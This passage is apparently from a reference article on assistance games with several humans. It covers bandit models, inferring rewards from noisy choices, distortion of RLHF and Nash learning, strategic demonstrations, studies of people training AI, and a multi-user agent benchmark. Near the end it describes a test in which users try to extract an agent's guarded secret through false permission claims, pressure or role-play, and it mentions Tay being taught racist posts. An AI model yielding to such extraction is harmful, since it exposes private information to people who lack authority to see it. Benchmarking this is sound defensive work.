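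For example, suppose the arms are three radio stations playing jazz, folk and rock, which are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ada. If she suggests them with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, the expected regret is at most about 3.2, however long the radio stays on. In a standard bandit, where the player must learn each arm's average reward from the rewards received, regret over T rounds must grow at least in proportion to log T.

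Copying can fail if the human is still learning. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, which she knows, and another gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. She tries the second arm once, gets 0, and suggests the first arm from then on. If the assistant copies her most frequent suggestion and breaks ties in favour of the latest, neither of them ever tries the second arm again. With probability 0.2, the pair lose an average of 0.3 a round forever. An assistant can prevent this by pulling every arm occasionally, at a decreasing rate. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then goes to zero, provided the human most often suggests the arm with the best record so far.

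A person who plays better alone may be harder to assist. Consider a human who stays with the last arm if it gave a reward of 1 and switches to another at random if it gave 0. Alone, she keeps leaving good arms, and her regret grows in proportion to T. But when she suggests arms to an assistant, it can infer the last reward exactly from whether she suggests the arm just pulled, so it can follow the best bandit strategy as if it saw the rewards.

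In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, a trained assistant reduced this human's regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. The help raised her total reward by 3.75, but it raised the reward of a human using Thompson sampling by only 0.60. Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one. It eventually finds the best arm without help, but its random choices reveal less about the rewards behind them. Across the strategies in the experiment, assisted regret tended to be lower when the first five rounds of suggestions revealed more about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

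These humans were all simulated, and the assistant had been trained for the strategy they actually used. When it instead wrongly assumed that the human already knew the arms, most of the learners did worse than with no help.

### Adding a second person

In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues defined a bandit with N humans. In each of T rounds, the assistant either chooses a human to pull an arm or pulls one itself. Arm a gives human h a fixed reward R_h(a) between 0 and 1. Each person's rewards add up to 1 across the arms, an assumption that puts everyone's rewards on a common scale. The humans know their own rewards. The assistant sees who pulled which arm but not the rewards, and it tries to minimise regret, measured by the humans' average reward.

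For now, the humans are not strategic. They pull arms according to the noisy-choice rule, whatever the assistant does with the information. Only the assistant has a decision to make, so analyzing the game requires no equilibrium concept. Whether the assistant commits to a rule in advance also makes no difference.

Suppose Ada shares the radio with Ben. Their rewards come from an example in Fickinger and colleagues' December paper.

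| | Jazz | Folk | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | **0.4** | 0.3 |

If both people choose without error, Ada always plays jazz and Ben always plays rock, so neither plays folk, the best station for the pair. An assistant that watches them for a while and then settles on one of their favourites loses 0.1 a round compared with playing folk, or 100 over 1,000 rounds. Watching for longer doesn't help, because each person keeps making the same choice.

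The July paper states the contrast as two theorems about an assistant that explores and then settles on an arm. Regret is zero with one error-free human, because even the first pull is of the best arm, but with several, regret grows in proportion to T for some rewards.

Ada and Ben would make the same choices if their rewards were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the assistant cannot tell from their choices whether folk is a good compromise. With those rewards, folk would be worth nothing to either of them, and playing it would lose 0.5 a round. The assistant minimizes its worst-case loss by playing folk a sixth of the time, which loses about 0.083 a round in either case. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two cases, whatever the assistant does.

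### Why errors help

Now suppose Ada and Ben make errors, with a rationality parameter of β = 5. Ada's probabilities of playing jazz, folk and rock are proportional to e³, e² and 1, or about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Ben's are the reverse. An assistant that knows β can turn the noisy-choice rule around:

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) · ln(P(a) / P(b)).

For Ada, the difference in reward between jazz and folk is ln(0.705/0.259)/5 = 0.2, and the same calculation gives 0.4 between folk and rock. These differences are enough to find the best station, because adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change which station has the highest average. Since Ada's rewards add up to 1, the assistant can also recover the rewards themselves, which are 0.6 for jazz, 0.4 for folk and 0 for rock.

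Counting choices worked for one person but would fail here. If Ada and Ben choose equally often, jazz and rock each get about 37% of the choices and folk gets 26%. Folk would come first only if β were below about 2.4.

How much data the assistant needs depends on how noisy the choices are. For folk's estimated lead to be twice its standard error, the assistant needs about 150 choices from each person at β = 5. At β = 1 it needs about 1,250, because the choices are closer to random. If β is very high, the informative errors are very rare. At β = 20, Ben would play jazz about once in 166,000 choices.

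The assistant can learn the average rewards by counting choices if people choose each option with a probability equal to its utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, recall a model by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which people vote this way. Ada would then play jazz 60% of the time and folk 40%, and Ben would play rock 60% of the time and folk 40%. Their combined choices would be 30% jazz, 40% folk and 30% rock, which match the average rewards in the table, so the assistant wouldn't need to know who had made which choice.

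Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a more general result for one person, that noisy choices can be arbitrarily more informative about a reward than error-free ones. They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism, in small random decision problems. For seven of the eight, at some strength of the irrationality, an assistant with the correct model of the person inferred the reward better than it did from perfectly rational behaviour. When the assistant instead treated systematic biases as noise, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

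With two people, assuming the same β for both can also give too much weight to the one who chooses more consistently, as happened when Ada and Ben steered the robot. If Ada's β is 5 and Ben's is 15, but the assistant assumes 15 for both, it plays rock, Ben's favourite.

### Eliciting a whole ranking

An assistant can learn more from people who choose without error if it gives them a reason to reveal their second and third choices. Fickinger and colleagues' December paper proposes an algorithm that does this by giving each person the reward of any particular arm at most once. The algorithm assumes that the assistant can decide whether a human receives the reward of the arm they choose.

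1. In round t, each human chooses an arm. If it is new for that human, the assistant pays out its reward and adds 1/t to its score. A repeated arm earns no reward and no score.
2. After each round, the assistant stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and picks one of the M arms uniformly at random.
3. If it hasn't stopped after M rounds, it picks an arm with probability proportional to its score.

The probability of getting through all M rounds is exactly 1/2, so the final choice is uniformly random half the time and based on the scores half the time. (The July paper gives 2^(−1/M), which is the probability of going on, as the probability of stopping, apparently by mistake.)

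If Ada and Ben choose in their true orders, jazz scores 1 from Ada and 1/3 from Ben, folk scores 1/2 from each, and rock scores 1/3 and 1. The totals are 4/3, 1 and 4/3. With the random half included, the assistant picks folk with probability 0.30 and each of the others with probability 0.35, and the average reward is 0.330. This is better than playing one person's favourite (0.300) but slightly worse than picking a station at random (0.333).

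The algorithm does poorly in this example because a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is. Rewards of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) would give the same rankings but make folk the worst station for the pair. The algorithm is designed for the worst case, which voting theorists measure by distortion. Distortion is the best attainable welfare divided by the welfare a rule achieves, for the rewards that make this ratio largest. For the rewards in the table, the ratio is 0.4/0.330, or about 1.21.

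Fickinger and colleagues state, based on earlier work on voting, that the algorithm's distortion is of order √(M log M). The bound follows in four steps. Let V be the best arm's reward summed over the N people, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M.

1. An arm that someone ranks in place t is worth at most 1/t to them, because t arms are worth at least that much and all their rewards add up to 1. The best arm's score is therefore at least V.
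2. All the scores add up to N · H, so the score-based lottery picks the best arm with probability at least V/(N · H). This contributes at least V²/(N · H) to the expected total reward.
3. A random arm has an expected total reward of N/M.
4. Each lottery happens half the time, so the expected total is at least ½ · [N/M + V²/(N · H)]. This is never less than V/√(M · H), because the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product.

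The distortion is therefore at most √(M · H), and H grows like log M. The bound is about 2.35 with three arms and about 23 with 100.

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) compares this with other ways of using rankings. The harmonic rule, the voting rule behind the algorithm, is strategyproof when people submit whole rankings, and no strategyproof rule has distortion of a lower order. If the rule doesn't have to be strategyproof, the best possible order is √M, which the paper achieves with a new rule.

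These results depend on randomness, because a rule that always picks a definite winner has distortion of order M² at best, which counting first choices achieves. The assistant must therefore commit to its lottery even if it thinks one arm is probably best. If everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1 instead of adding up to 1, the distortion of the harmonic rule rises to order M^(2/3) · (log M)^(1/3).

### Would people choose in their true order?

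The bound holds only if people's choices reveal their true rankings. Someone who thinks only about the next reward would reveal theirs, since repeating an arm gives no reward. Fickinger and colleagues argue that people who look further ahead would too, because they discount later rewards and so take the best ones first.

The true order is best even without discounting, because the assistant may stop early. With three stations, Ada reaches the second round with probability 0.79. Choosing jazz, folk and then rock gives her an expected 0.6 + 0.79 × 0.4 = 0.92 from her own choices, while starting with folk and then choosing jazz gives her 0.88. The true order is also better for her in the final lottery, because it gives the largest of her three scores (1, 1/2 and 1/3) to her favourite.

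However, Ada can do better than a complete ranking. In the third round she can choose jazz again instead of rock. She gives up no reward by doing so, since rock is worth 0 to her, and she keeps rock from getting another 1/3. If Ben ranks all three stations, her expected reward from the score-based lottery rises from 0.33 to 0.36. A forward-looking Ada therefore chooses in her true order but leaves out her worst station.

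The distortion bound still holds if people leave out only arms that are worth nothing to them. The derivation assumes that each person gives an arm a score at least as high as its value to them, and a score of zero meets this condition for a worthless arm.

People could also leave out arms that they value a little. Suppose Ada's rewards were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. By skipping rock, she would lose 0.2 immediately and raise her expected reward from the final choice by only about 0.011. She would skip it only if the final station mattered to her more than about 18 times as much as one of her own choices, for example because it would stay on for weeks. Rock's score from her would then be lower than its value to her, and the derivation would no longer apply.

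### Distortion when each person answers once

Gölz and colleagues apply distortion to language models trained on people's preferences. In their setup, each of many users has a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible response. Each user compares one pair of responses by the noisy-choice rule, with the same β for everyone. The developer wants to maximize the users' average utility.

This is harder than the bandit with Ada and Ben, because the bandit assistant knows who made each choice and can watch the same person many times. Gölz and colleagues note that repeated comparisons by a single user would reveal that user's utilities, up to an added constant. One comparison from each of many strangers doesn't, even with unlimited data. They prove that no training method can then guarantee a distortion below

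(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. The limit is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. As with the radio, people who choose more reliably reveal less about how much they care.

The proof uses a case where comparisons can't distinguish the response with the highest average utility from worse ones. For example, let β be 5, and suppose about 20% of users get 1 from response A and nothing from any other, while the rest get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. A's average utility is about 0.20, and every other response's is about 0.08. When A is compared with another response, the 20% almost always choose A, while the rest choose the other response only 62% of the time because the difference for them is only 0.1. These effects cancel, so in every comparison, with or without A, the two responses are equally likely to be chosen.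 The developer can't tell which response is A, and with many responses a guess will almost certainly be wrong.

Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, achieves the limit exactly. Standard RLHF fits one reward to everyone's answers. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the limit, which is 6.4 at β = 5.

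These figures for RLHF assume that training can change the model freely. Developers usually constrain it to stay close to the original model, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The fitted reward is most accurate for pairs of responses that users compare often, but the constraint may force a choice between two that they rarely compare. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under the constraint.

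A developer can do better by giving different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, assume that a model has data on which group or groups each user belongs to, for example from account settings. Their method still needs only one comparison per user, and with unlimited data it gives every group the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite and the model is allowed to give it to them, that group's distortion approaches 1.

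The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings for measuring welfare. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Separate radios would help Ada and Ben in the same way, since each could have their favourite station and a reward of 0.6. While they share one radio, the assistant can give them at most 0.4 each.

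## Choosing arms to sway the assistant, and what it costs

In the last section, the people sharing the radio mostly played what they liked and ignored the effect on the assistant. But Ada will have to listen to the station the assistant settles on. She may therefore play folk when she would rather hear jazz, if this leads the assistant to a final choice she prefers, though she has to listen to folk in the meantime.

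In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues studied a version of the bandit in which each human pulls an arm T times and the assistant then pulls one arm, following a rule it has fixed in advance. Each human knows their own rewards and wants the highest value of

κ · (reward from demonstrating) + (reward from the assistant's later action).

The demonstration weight κ is larger when people demonstrate more and smaller when the assistant acts more often afterwards. If Ada plays jazz 30 times and the assistant then plays one song, κ is in effect 30. The July paper weights the demonstrations by α and the assistant's actions by 1 − α, so κ = α/(1 − α). At κ = 0, rewards during demonstration don't count, and by Gibbard's theorem the only straightforward rules are trivial. Most of the results below concern dominant strategies, so they need no prior over rewards.

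### Signals that cost something

Economists have several models in which people lose something by misleading others. The loss may come from guilt, from concern for the other person, or from a system that detects and punishes any lie too far from the truth. In their December paper, Fickinger and colleagues describe their model as a soft version of the last kind. In the bandit, a person who pulls a worse arm gets a worse reward, so nobody has to detect anything.

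Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a sender who is penalized more for bigger lies. The sender knows a number t between 0 and 1 and makes a claim about it to a receiver, who then acts. In his main example, the receiver wants the action to equal t, the sender wants it to equal t + b, and claiming x lowers the sender's payoff by k · (x − t)². The receiver is free to choose how to respond, so the solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

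In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and subtracts the exaggeration, so it infers most senders' numbers correctly. A sender who told the truth would be underestimated, because the receiver would still subtract. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, for example, a sender whose number is 0.5 claims about 0.6, and the receiver infers 0.5. Senders near the top run out of higher numbers to claim, so everyone above about 0.86 claims 1, and the receiver can't tell them apart. As k grows, claims approach the truth but don't reach it at any finite k.

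Exaggeration never quite disappears in this model because a very small lie sacrifices almost nothing. But a bandit has a finite number of arms, so there is a smallest possible lie. If Ada's rewards for jazz, folk and rock are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, a misleading pull loses her at least 0.2, so a large enough κ can make her completely honest. The problem returns for people whose two favourite arms have nearly equal rewards, since their smallest lie loses them very little.

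Kartik also shows that a lying cost can come from the receiver's behavior. If the receiver takes claims literally with probability q, the sender behaves as though lying had a cost of intensity k = q/(1 − q), because a claim that is too high may produce an action higher than even the sender wants. An assistant that sometimes takes demonstrations at face value could discourage extreme exaggeration in the same way. People would still exaggerate somewhat, because a sender facing a literal receiver does best by claiming more than the truth.

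### How many pulls keep people honest

The July paper measures a strategy's truthfulness by the share of a person's pulls that go to one of their best arms. Let R* be the person's best reward, Δ the smallest gap between R* and a lower reward, and g a share between 0 and 1. The result says that if

T > R* / ((1 − g) · Δ),

then every strategy with truthfulness below g is strictly dominated by a truthful one. Suppose that a person's payoff comes only from their own pulls and the assistant's final pull. The bound then follows in three steps:

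1. A person with truthfulness below g pulls worse arms more than (1 − g) · T times. Each of these pulls loses at least Δ, so the total loss is more than (1 − g) · T · Δ.
2. The assistant's final pull is worth between 0 and R*, so misleading the assistant can gain at most R*.
3. If (1 − g) · T · Δ is at least R*, the loss exceeds any possible gain, whatever the others do.

For Ada, R* is 0.6 and Δ is 0.2. With g = 0.9, the bound is 0.6/(0.1 × 0.2) = 30, so once she has more than 30 pulls she should play jazz at least 90% of the time.

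The same reasoning limits the number of misleading pulls. Ada loses at least 0.8 by making four, which is more than the 0.6 she could gain, so she should never make more than three, whether she has 30 pulls or 3,000. Extra pulls lower the share that are misleading, but not necessarily the number. If the assistant looked only at each person's last pull, Ada could influence it fully by making just that pull misleading, however long the learning phase lasted.

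A longer learning phase helps more if the assistant spreads a person's influence over all their pulls. Fickinger and colleagues propose a rule that counts the arm each person pulls most often as one vote and picks the arm with the most votes. Under this rule, nobody is a dictator and any arm can win. To change her vote, Ada would have to give at least half her pulls to arms she likes less. Seven pulls are enough to deter her, because she would need at least four misleading ones. In general, the rule makes honesty a dominant strategy when T exceeds 2C/ε, where C is an upper limit on the best reward and each person's favourite arm yields more than ε above their next choice.

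These numbers apply when the assistant acts once. If the station it chooses stays on for 1,000 songs, the possible gain is 1,000 times as large, and the bound for Ada rises from 30 pulls to 30,000.

### When other people react

The proof of the bound still works if the other humans react to what Ada does, as long as her payoff comes only from her own pulls and the final choice. Their reactions can then affect her payoff only through that choice, which is worth at most R*.

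The payoff as written in the July paper, however, adds up a person's rewards from every pull, including pulls by other people, and each person's strategy may depend on all earlier pulls. This fits a shared radio, where Ada hears Ben's choices as well as her own. If Ben's rewards are 0, 0.4 and 0.6 and each person pulls once, the payoffs are as follows, with Ada's first.

| | Ben plays folk | Ben plays rock |
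|---|---|---|
| Ada plays folk | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 1.0 |
| Ada plays jazz | 1.0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the choice of network software in the background section. In a single round, each person does better by playing their own favourite, whatever the other plays, but both prefer two folk songs to one jazz song and one rock song.

Suppose Ada and Ben take turns for 31 rounds, and Ben replies to folk with folk and to jazz with rock. Ada gets 31 × 0.8 = 24.8 if she always plays folk and 31 × 0.6 = 18.6 if she always plays jazz. The assistant's final pull can't make up the difference. A strategy with a truthfulness of zero therefore beats the truthful one, although T is above 30. The bound fails for this broader payoff once people can react to each other.

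In this case the failure is good for both Ada and Ben. They hear more music they like, and an assistant that copies what it has heard chooses folk, the best station for the pair. But Ben might not keep to his strategy. If both know which round is the last, he has no reason to return the favour then, and cooperation can break down in the earlier rounds too, one by one back to the first. It can last if the end is uncertain. Leaving aside the assistant's choice, each has enough reason to keep playing folk if every round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another.

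### Three voters and three stations

The July and December papers both measure how much a cost of demonstrating reduces manipulation in a small election. Three people each vote for one of three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each person's utilities add up to 1.

Suppose Cleo joins Ada and Ben. If Ben and Cleo vote for the same station, Ada's vote changes nothing. Otherwise, her expected reward from the final choice is as follows.

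| The other two vote for | Ada votes jazz | Ada votes folk |
|---|---|---|
| jazz and folk | **0.6** | 0.4 |
| jazz and rock | **0.6** | 0.33 |
| folk and rock | 0.33 | **0.4** |

In the last row, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to Ada because her utilities sum to 1. She does better by voting for folk, her second choice. The same holds for anyone whose second choice is worth more than 1/3, and voting for one's third choice never helps.

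The possible sets of three utilities that add up to 1 form a triangle, called a simplex. A person's second choice is worth more than 1/3 exactly when two of their utilities exceed 1/3. For any pair of options, the points where both are worth more than 1/3 form a smaller triangle with sides a third as long, which covers 1/9 of the area. There are three pairs, so 1/3 of the simplex is manipulable.

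Now give the vote itself a reward with weight κ. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of a person's first and second choices, and the other two people vote for the second and third, an honest vote is worth κu₁ + 1/3 and a vote for the second choice is worth κu₂ + u₂. Switching pays when

(1 + κ) · u₂ > κ · u₁ + 1/3.

At κ = 1, Ada gets 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 from an honest vote and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from switching, so she votes honestly. Each of the three small triangles shrinks to a third of its area, which leaves 1/9 of the simplex manipulable. For any κ, the manipulable share is 1/(3 · (1 + 2κ)).

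| κ | Manipulable share of the simplex |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/9 |
| 10 | 1/63 |
| 100 | 1/603 |

The December paper gives the same shares for κ = 0 and κ = 1. The July paper gives 1/9 as the share that is manipulable when people announce their preferences but not when they demonstrate them. By this calculation, that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, and 1/9 is the share that remains manipulable despite the cost.

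The share falls quickly but never reaches zero. The people who remain in it value their top two options almost equally and dislike the third. They lose very little by voting for their second choice, like the senders in Kartik's model who tell very small lies.

### Collegial mechanisms

In December, Fickinger and colleagues extended the idea from arms to whole demonstrations. They call a mechanism collegial if the people obtain a large enough share of the reward through their own work. They state two conditions under which every mechanism is straightforward, however it turns demonstrations into actions:

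- If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, κ must be greater than M.
- If rewards can be any real numbers up to M, κ must be greater than M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one.

In a task with one step, a person who demonstrates something other than a best action loses at least κ times the smallest gap, and can gain at most M from the assistant's later action. With whole-number rewards the smallest gap is at least 1, which gives the simpler condition. For Ada's rewards, with M = 0.6, the second condition requires κ to be greater than 0.6/0.2 = 3. Because the condition has to cover the worst possible mechanism, it can require a larger κ than a given rule needs. In the three-person election, a κ of 1/3 is enough to keep Ada honest.

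Gibbard's theorem assumes that people can have any preferences over the outcomes and care about their strategies only because of those outcomes. The second assumption fails when a demonstration directly rewards the demonstrator, so the conditions don't contradict the theorem.

The claim as stated fails when votes can tie. Suppose Ada values jazz and folk at 2 each and rock at 0, and the three people vote as before. If the others vote for jazz and rock, Ada should vote for jazz, which then wins and gives her 2 instead of the 4/3 she would expect from a three-way tie. If the others vote for folk and rock, she should vote for folk. Both votes give her the same direct reward, so no value of κ makes one of them best in every case. Ada therefore has no dominant strategy, so the mechanism isn't straightforward.

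The weaker claim that everyone's best response is one of their own favourite demonstrations still holds in one-step tasks. The pull-count bound avoids the problem because it counts a pull of any best arm as truthful. But ties aren't rare in larger tasks. In a grid, for example, two routes that pass through equally good squares in a different order are worth the same.

Longer tasks need a larger κ because M limits only the reward for a single step, and misleading the assistant can increase a person's reward at every later step. Suppose Ada gets 3 from each jazz song, 2 from each folk song and 0 from rock. Each person demonstrates 30 songs, and the assistant then plays 30 songs from the station that most people started with, breaking ties at random. Since M is 3, a κ of 4 should be enough.

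If the other two start with folk and rock, Ada expects 30 × 5/3 = 50 from the assistant if she plays honestly. If she instead plays one folk song before her 29 jazz songs, folk wins and she gets 60 from the assistant. She gains 10 and gives up only 1 × 4 = 4 by playing the folk song. If the others start with jazz and rock, she should start with jazz. Her best demonstration therefore depends on theirs, even though κ is greater than M.

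If a task has T steps and whole-number rewards, and each demonstration determines the total, then κ > T · M (κ > 90 in this example) guarantees that only a best demonstration can be a best response, though ties still cause the same difficulty.

With real-valued rewards, the relevant gap is between total rewards. Suppose one route through an office gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and another gives 0.6 and then 0.39. The best single reward exceeds the next by 0.4, so the stated condition requires only κ > 1/0.4 = 2.5. But the routes' totals are 1 and 0.99, so showing the wrong route loses only 0.01, while the assistant's later behaviour can be worth up to 1. The safe condition is therefore κ > 1/0.01 = 100.

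### The gridworld at a high demonstration weight

Fickinger and colleagues also tested the idea in the gridworld they had used for feature matching. One simulated human was always honest, and the other calculated a strategic demonstration for different values of κ. When κ exceeded about 100, the strategic human had an incentive to be honest, and the total welfare from the robot's behaviour rose significantly.

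The figure of 100 is not a test of the theoretical conditions. The simulated human maximises κ times the reward from the demonstration, minus the squared distance between the demonstration's features and the features that would bring the average to the human's target. This distance stands in for the reward from the robot's behaviour, but on a different scale. If a demonstration is 50 visits short of its aim for one kind of square, one more visit reduces the squared distance by 50² − 49² = 99. If that visit also lowers the demonstrator's reward by 1, honesty is better only when κ exceeds 99. Counting features in different units would change this threshold.

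In the experiment, a solver that exaggerated when demonstrations didn't count toward the reward stopped exaggerating when they counted enough. The experiment used one pair of humans, only one of whom was strategic.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to post racist comments. They say the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous tweets, because people who wrote profane examples would have faced consequences. But fear of consequences could also distort the data. People are more cautious at work than with friends, and a chatbot trained on their work accounts would learn that caution.

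### What honest pulls cost the group

An honest person pulls the arm that is best for them, which may not be good for anybody else. If the assistant lengthens the learning phase to keep Ada and Ben honest, they have to listen to more jazz and rock, although folk would suit the pair better.

It also learns little in return, since honest, error-free pulls never show that folk is the best compromise. Fickinger and colleagues added the ranking algorithm to get around this.

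Strategic voting can even serve the group better than honest voting. Suppose Cleo's rewards for jazz, folk and rock are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The three people's total rewards are then 0.8 for jazz, 1.4 for folk and 0.8 for rock. If everyone votes honestly, each station gets one vote and the expected total is 1.0. If Ada votes for folk instead, folk wins and the total is 1.4. At κ = 1 she no longer wants to switch, although the group would still be better off if she did, because she would lose 0.2 on her own vote and the group would gain 0.4 from the final choice.

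The high stakes that keep people honest may also make them take more care with each pull. They would then make fewer of the errors that let an assistant infer how strong their preferences are.

The largest drawback is that people have less reason to be honest when the assistant does most of the work, which is when it is most useful. In the office-supplies game, where Ada has a θ of 0.48 and Ben has one of 0.2, Ada loses 0.08 on her own two items by making paperclips instead of staples, but gains 3.2 from the assistant's output. Her own items would have to count more than 40 times as much before she preferred staples, the honest choice. That is equivalent to making more than 80 items herself when the assistant makes 90.

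### How people behave when a system learns from them

These models assume that people notice when a system is learning from them and change their behaviour accordingly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, each of whom had two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose every song at random, so only the instructions differed between groups.

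Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the researchers told the other half that the study would be used to learn what people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither.

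People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and listened to each song for nearly a fifth less time. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the player faster. People who had heard that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard that listening time mattered.

The difference between 11.7 and 6.4 could partly reflect people doing what the instructions seemed to ask. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to explain this way, because each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, with no mention of which behaviour counted. Cen and colleagues expected that people with recommendations at stake might respond more strongly to information about the algorithm, but found no clear sign of this. Participants may have relied on what they already believed about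 music services.

The researchers also asked participants whether they try to influence algorithms in everyday life. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the answers as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. These shares are rough because they varied considerably across ten runs of the classification. Some participants described misleading choices much like Ada's. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear similar bands. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that the service wouldn't play too many similar ones.

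People sacrifice almost nothing by giving a thumbs-up, so the survey provides little evidence about how they respond to a higher κ. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer costs money. One player proposes how to split $10. If the other accepts, both are paid accordingly, and if the other rejects, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers between $1 and $6 from people and computers. Some knew that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session.

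These participants rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, than the control group did. There was no significant difference for fair offers. They were therefore willing to give up money to teach the AI, though very little was at stake. The bonus was 5% of the payoff from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost about 0.6 cents on average. The bonus rate was three times as high in the later session, which further favoured teaching over immediate earnings. The experiment doesn't show the most people would pay to influence a learning system.

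In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues told some participants that they would never meet the AI they were training, but that other people would. These participants also rejected more unfair offers. The models in this section can't explain this result, because each person in them cares only about their own reward. Someone who wants the assistant to be fair to others may give a demonstration that differs from their usual behaviour and still help the group.

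*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), by the same researchers, reported five further studies in which people again changed their behaviour to teach an AI the routines they wanted. According to their university, WashU, the change persisted after participants learned that their decisions no longer trained anything. If so, people may carry a misleading habit into situations where it has no strategic purpose, and an assistant could not assume that the behaviour it observes outside training is unaffected.

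A further question is how much thought people put into these choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, set out to separate intuitive responses that follow social norms from deliberate attempts at personal gain. The distinction matters for the bounds on κ, which assume that people weigh what they lose by making a misleading choice against what they gain. Someone who rejects an unfair offer out of habit might not respond to a change in the stakes at all.

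Neither the music player nor the 2023 ultimatum game had people compete to influence what a system learned. The listeners wanted good recommendations for themselves and the player was meant to provide them, so their situation is closer to the one-human game than to the contest between Ada and Ben. A direct test would need people with conflicting tastes who know that the same system is learning from all of them.

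Privacy rules often require organisations to disclose AI training and ask for consent, so people may increasingly know when a system is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, point out that these notices may change how people behave, and that those who consent may differ from those who refuse. An organisation that asks permission may therefore collect different data from one that observes people without telling them.

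## Language-model agents with several users

Coworkers who share an assistant built on a language model can send it conflicting instructions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, treat this as a decision problem with several principals and cite Fickinger and colleagues' work. They argue that training prepares models poorly for this problem. Training data usually has one user role, so messages from Ada and Ben reach the model as a single user message with two names in it. Training on ratings then reduces what different people want to one score.

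### A weighted sum with hard constraints

Each user i has an authority level pᵢ, a private context Cᵢ and a utility function Uᵢ. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F.

The priority weights wᵢ come from outside the model, and F is the set of actions that an explicit policy allows. The policy forbids the agent from satisfying a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and from revealing private information to anyone without permission. The earlier formula on the project page for *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* has only the weighted sum, which gives a CEO more weight than an intern.

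The constraints can change the decision. Suppose Ada is a manager with authority level 6, Ben is an intern with level 1, and their θs are again 0.48 and 0.2. With weights proportional to authority, 90 staples are worth (6 × 46.8 + 72)/7 = 50.4 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the agent makes staples. Under the precedence rule it makes 50 of each because Ada prefers them, although she gains only 3.2 and Ben loses 22. (The examples with Ada and Ben in this section, and the numbers in the other examples unless a source is named for them, are this reference's own.)

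The agent in this model is a planner that takes the users' messages as given and looks for the best permitted action. The formula has no term for how users might change their messages in response. The agent also has no hidden θ to infer, because Yang and colleagues fix the weights, utilities and permitted actions in advance. They say their tests measure compliance with explicit policies, and they leave the general problem of aggregating preferences to future work.

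### Three tests and 26 models

Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three scenarios:

- **Instruction following.** Between two and ten users send requests, some of which conflict. The agent has to decide which to accept, given each user's authority and an overall goal, and then carry out the accepted ones. A program checks details such as the length of a report.
- **Access control.** The agent guards a secret and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get it by claiming permission, applying pressure or playing a role.
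- **Meeting coordination.** The agent has to find a time that suits everyone whose attendance is required. In half the cases users state their availability at the start, and in the other half the agent has to ask for some of it.

The selection score accounts for both accepting wrong requests and missing right ones. It is twice the number of correctly accepted requests, divided by the sum of the number the agent accepted and the number it should have accepted. If the agent should accept four requests but accepts only three of them, plus a wrong one, it scores 6/8, or 75%. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing secret, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for. The table shows six of the 26 models, with scores in per cent.

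| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
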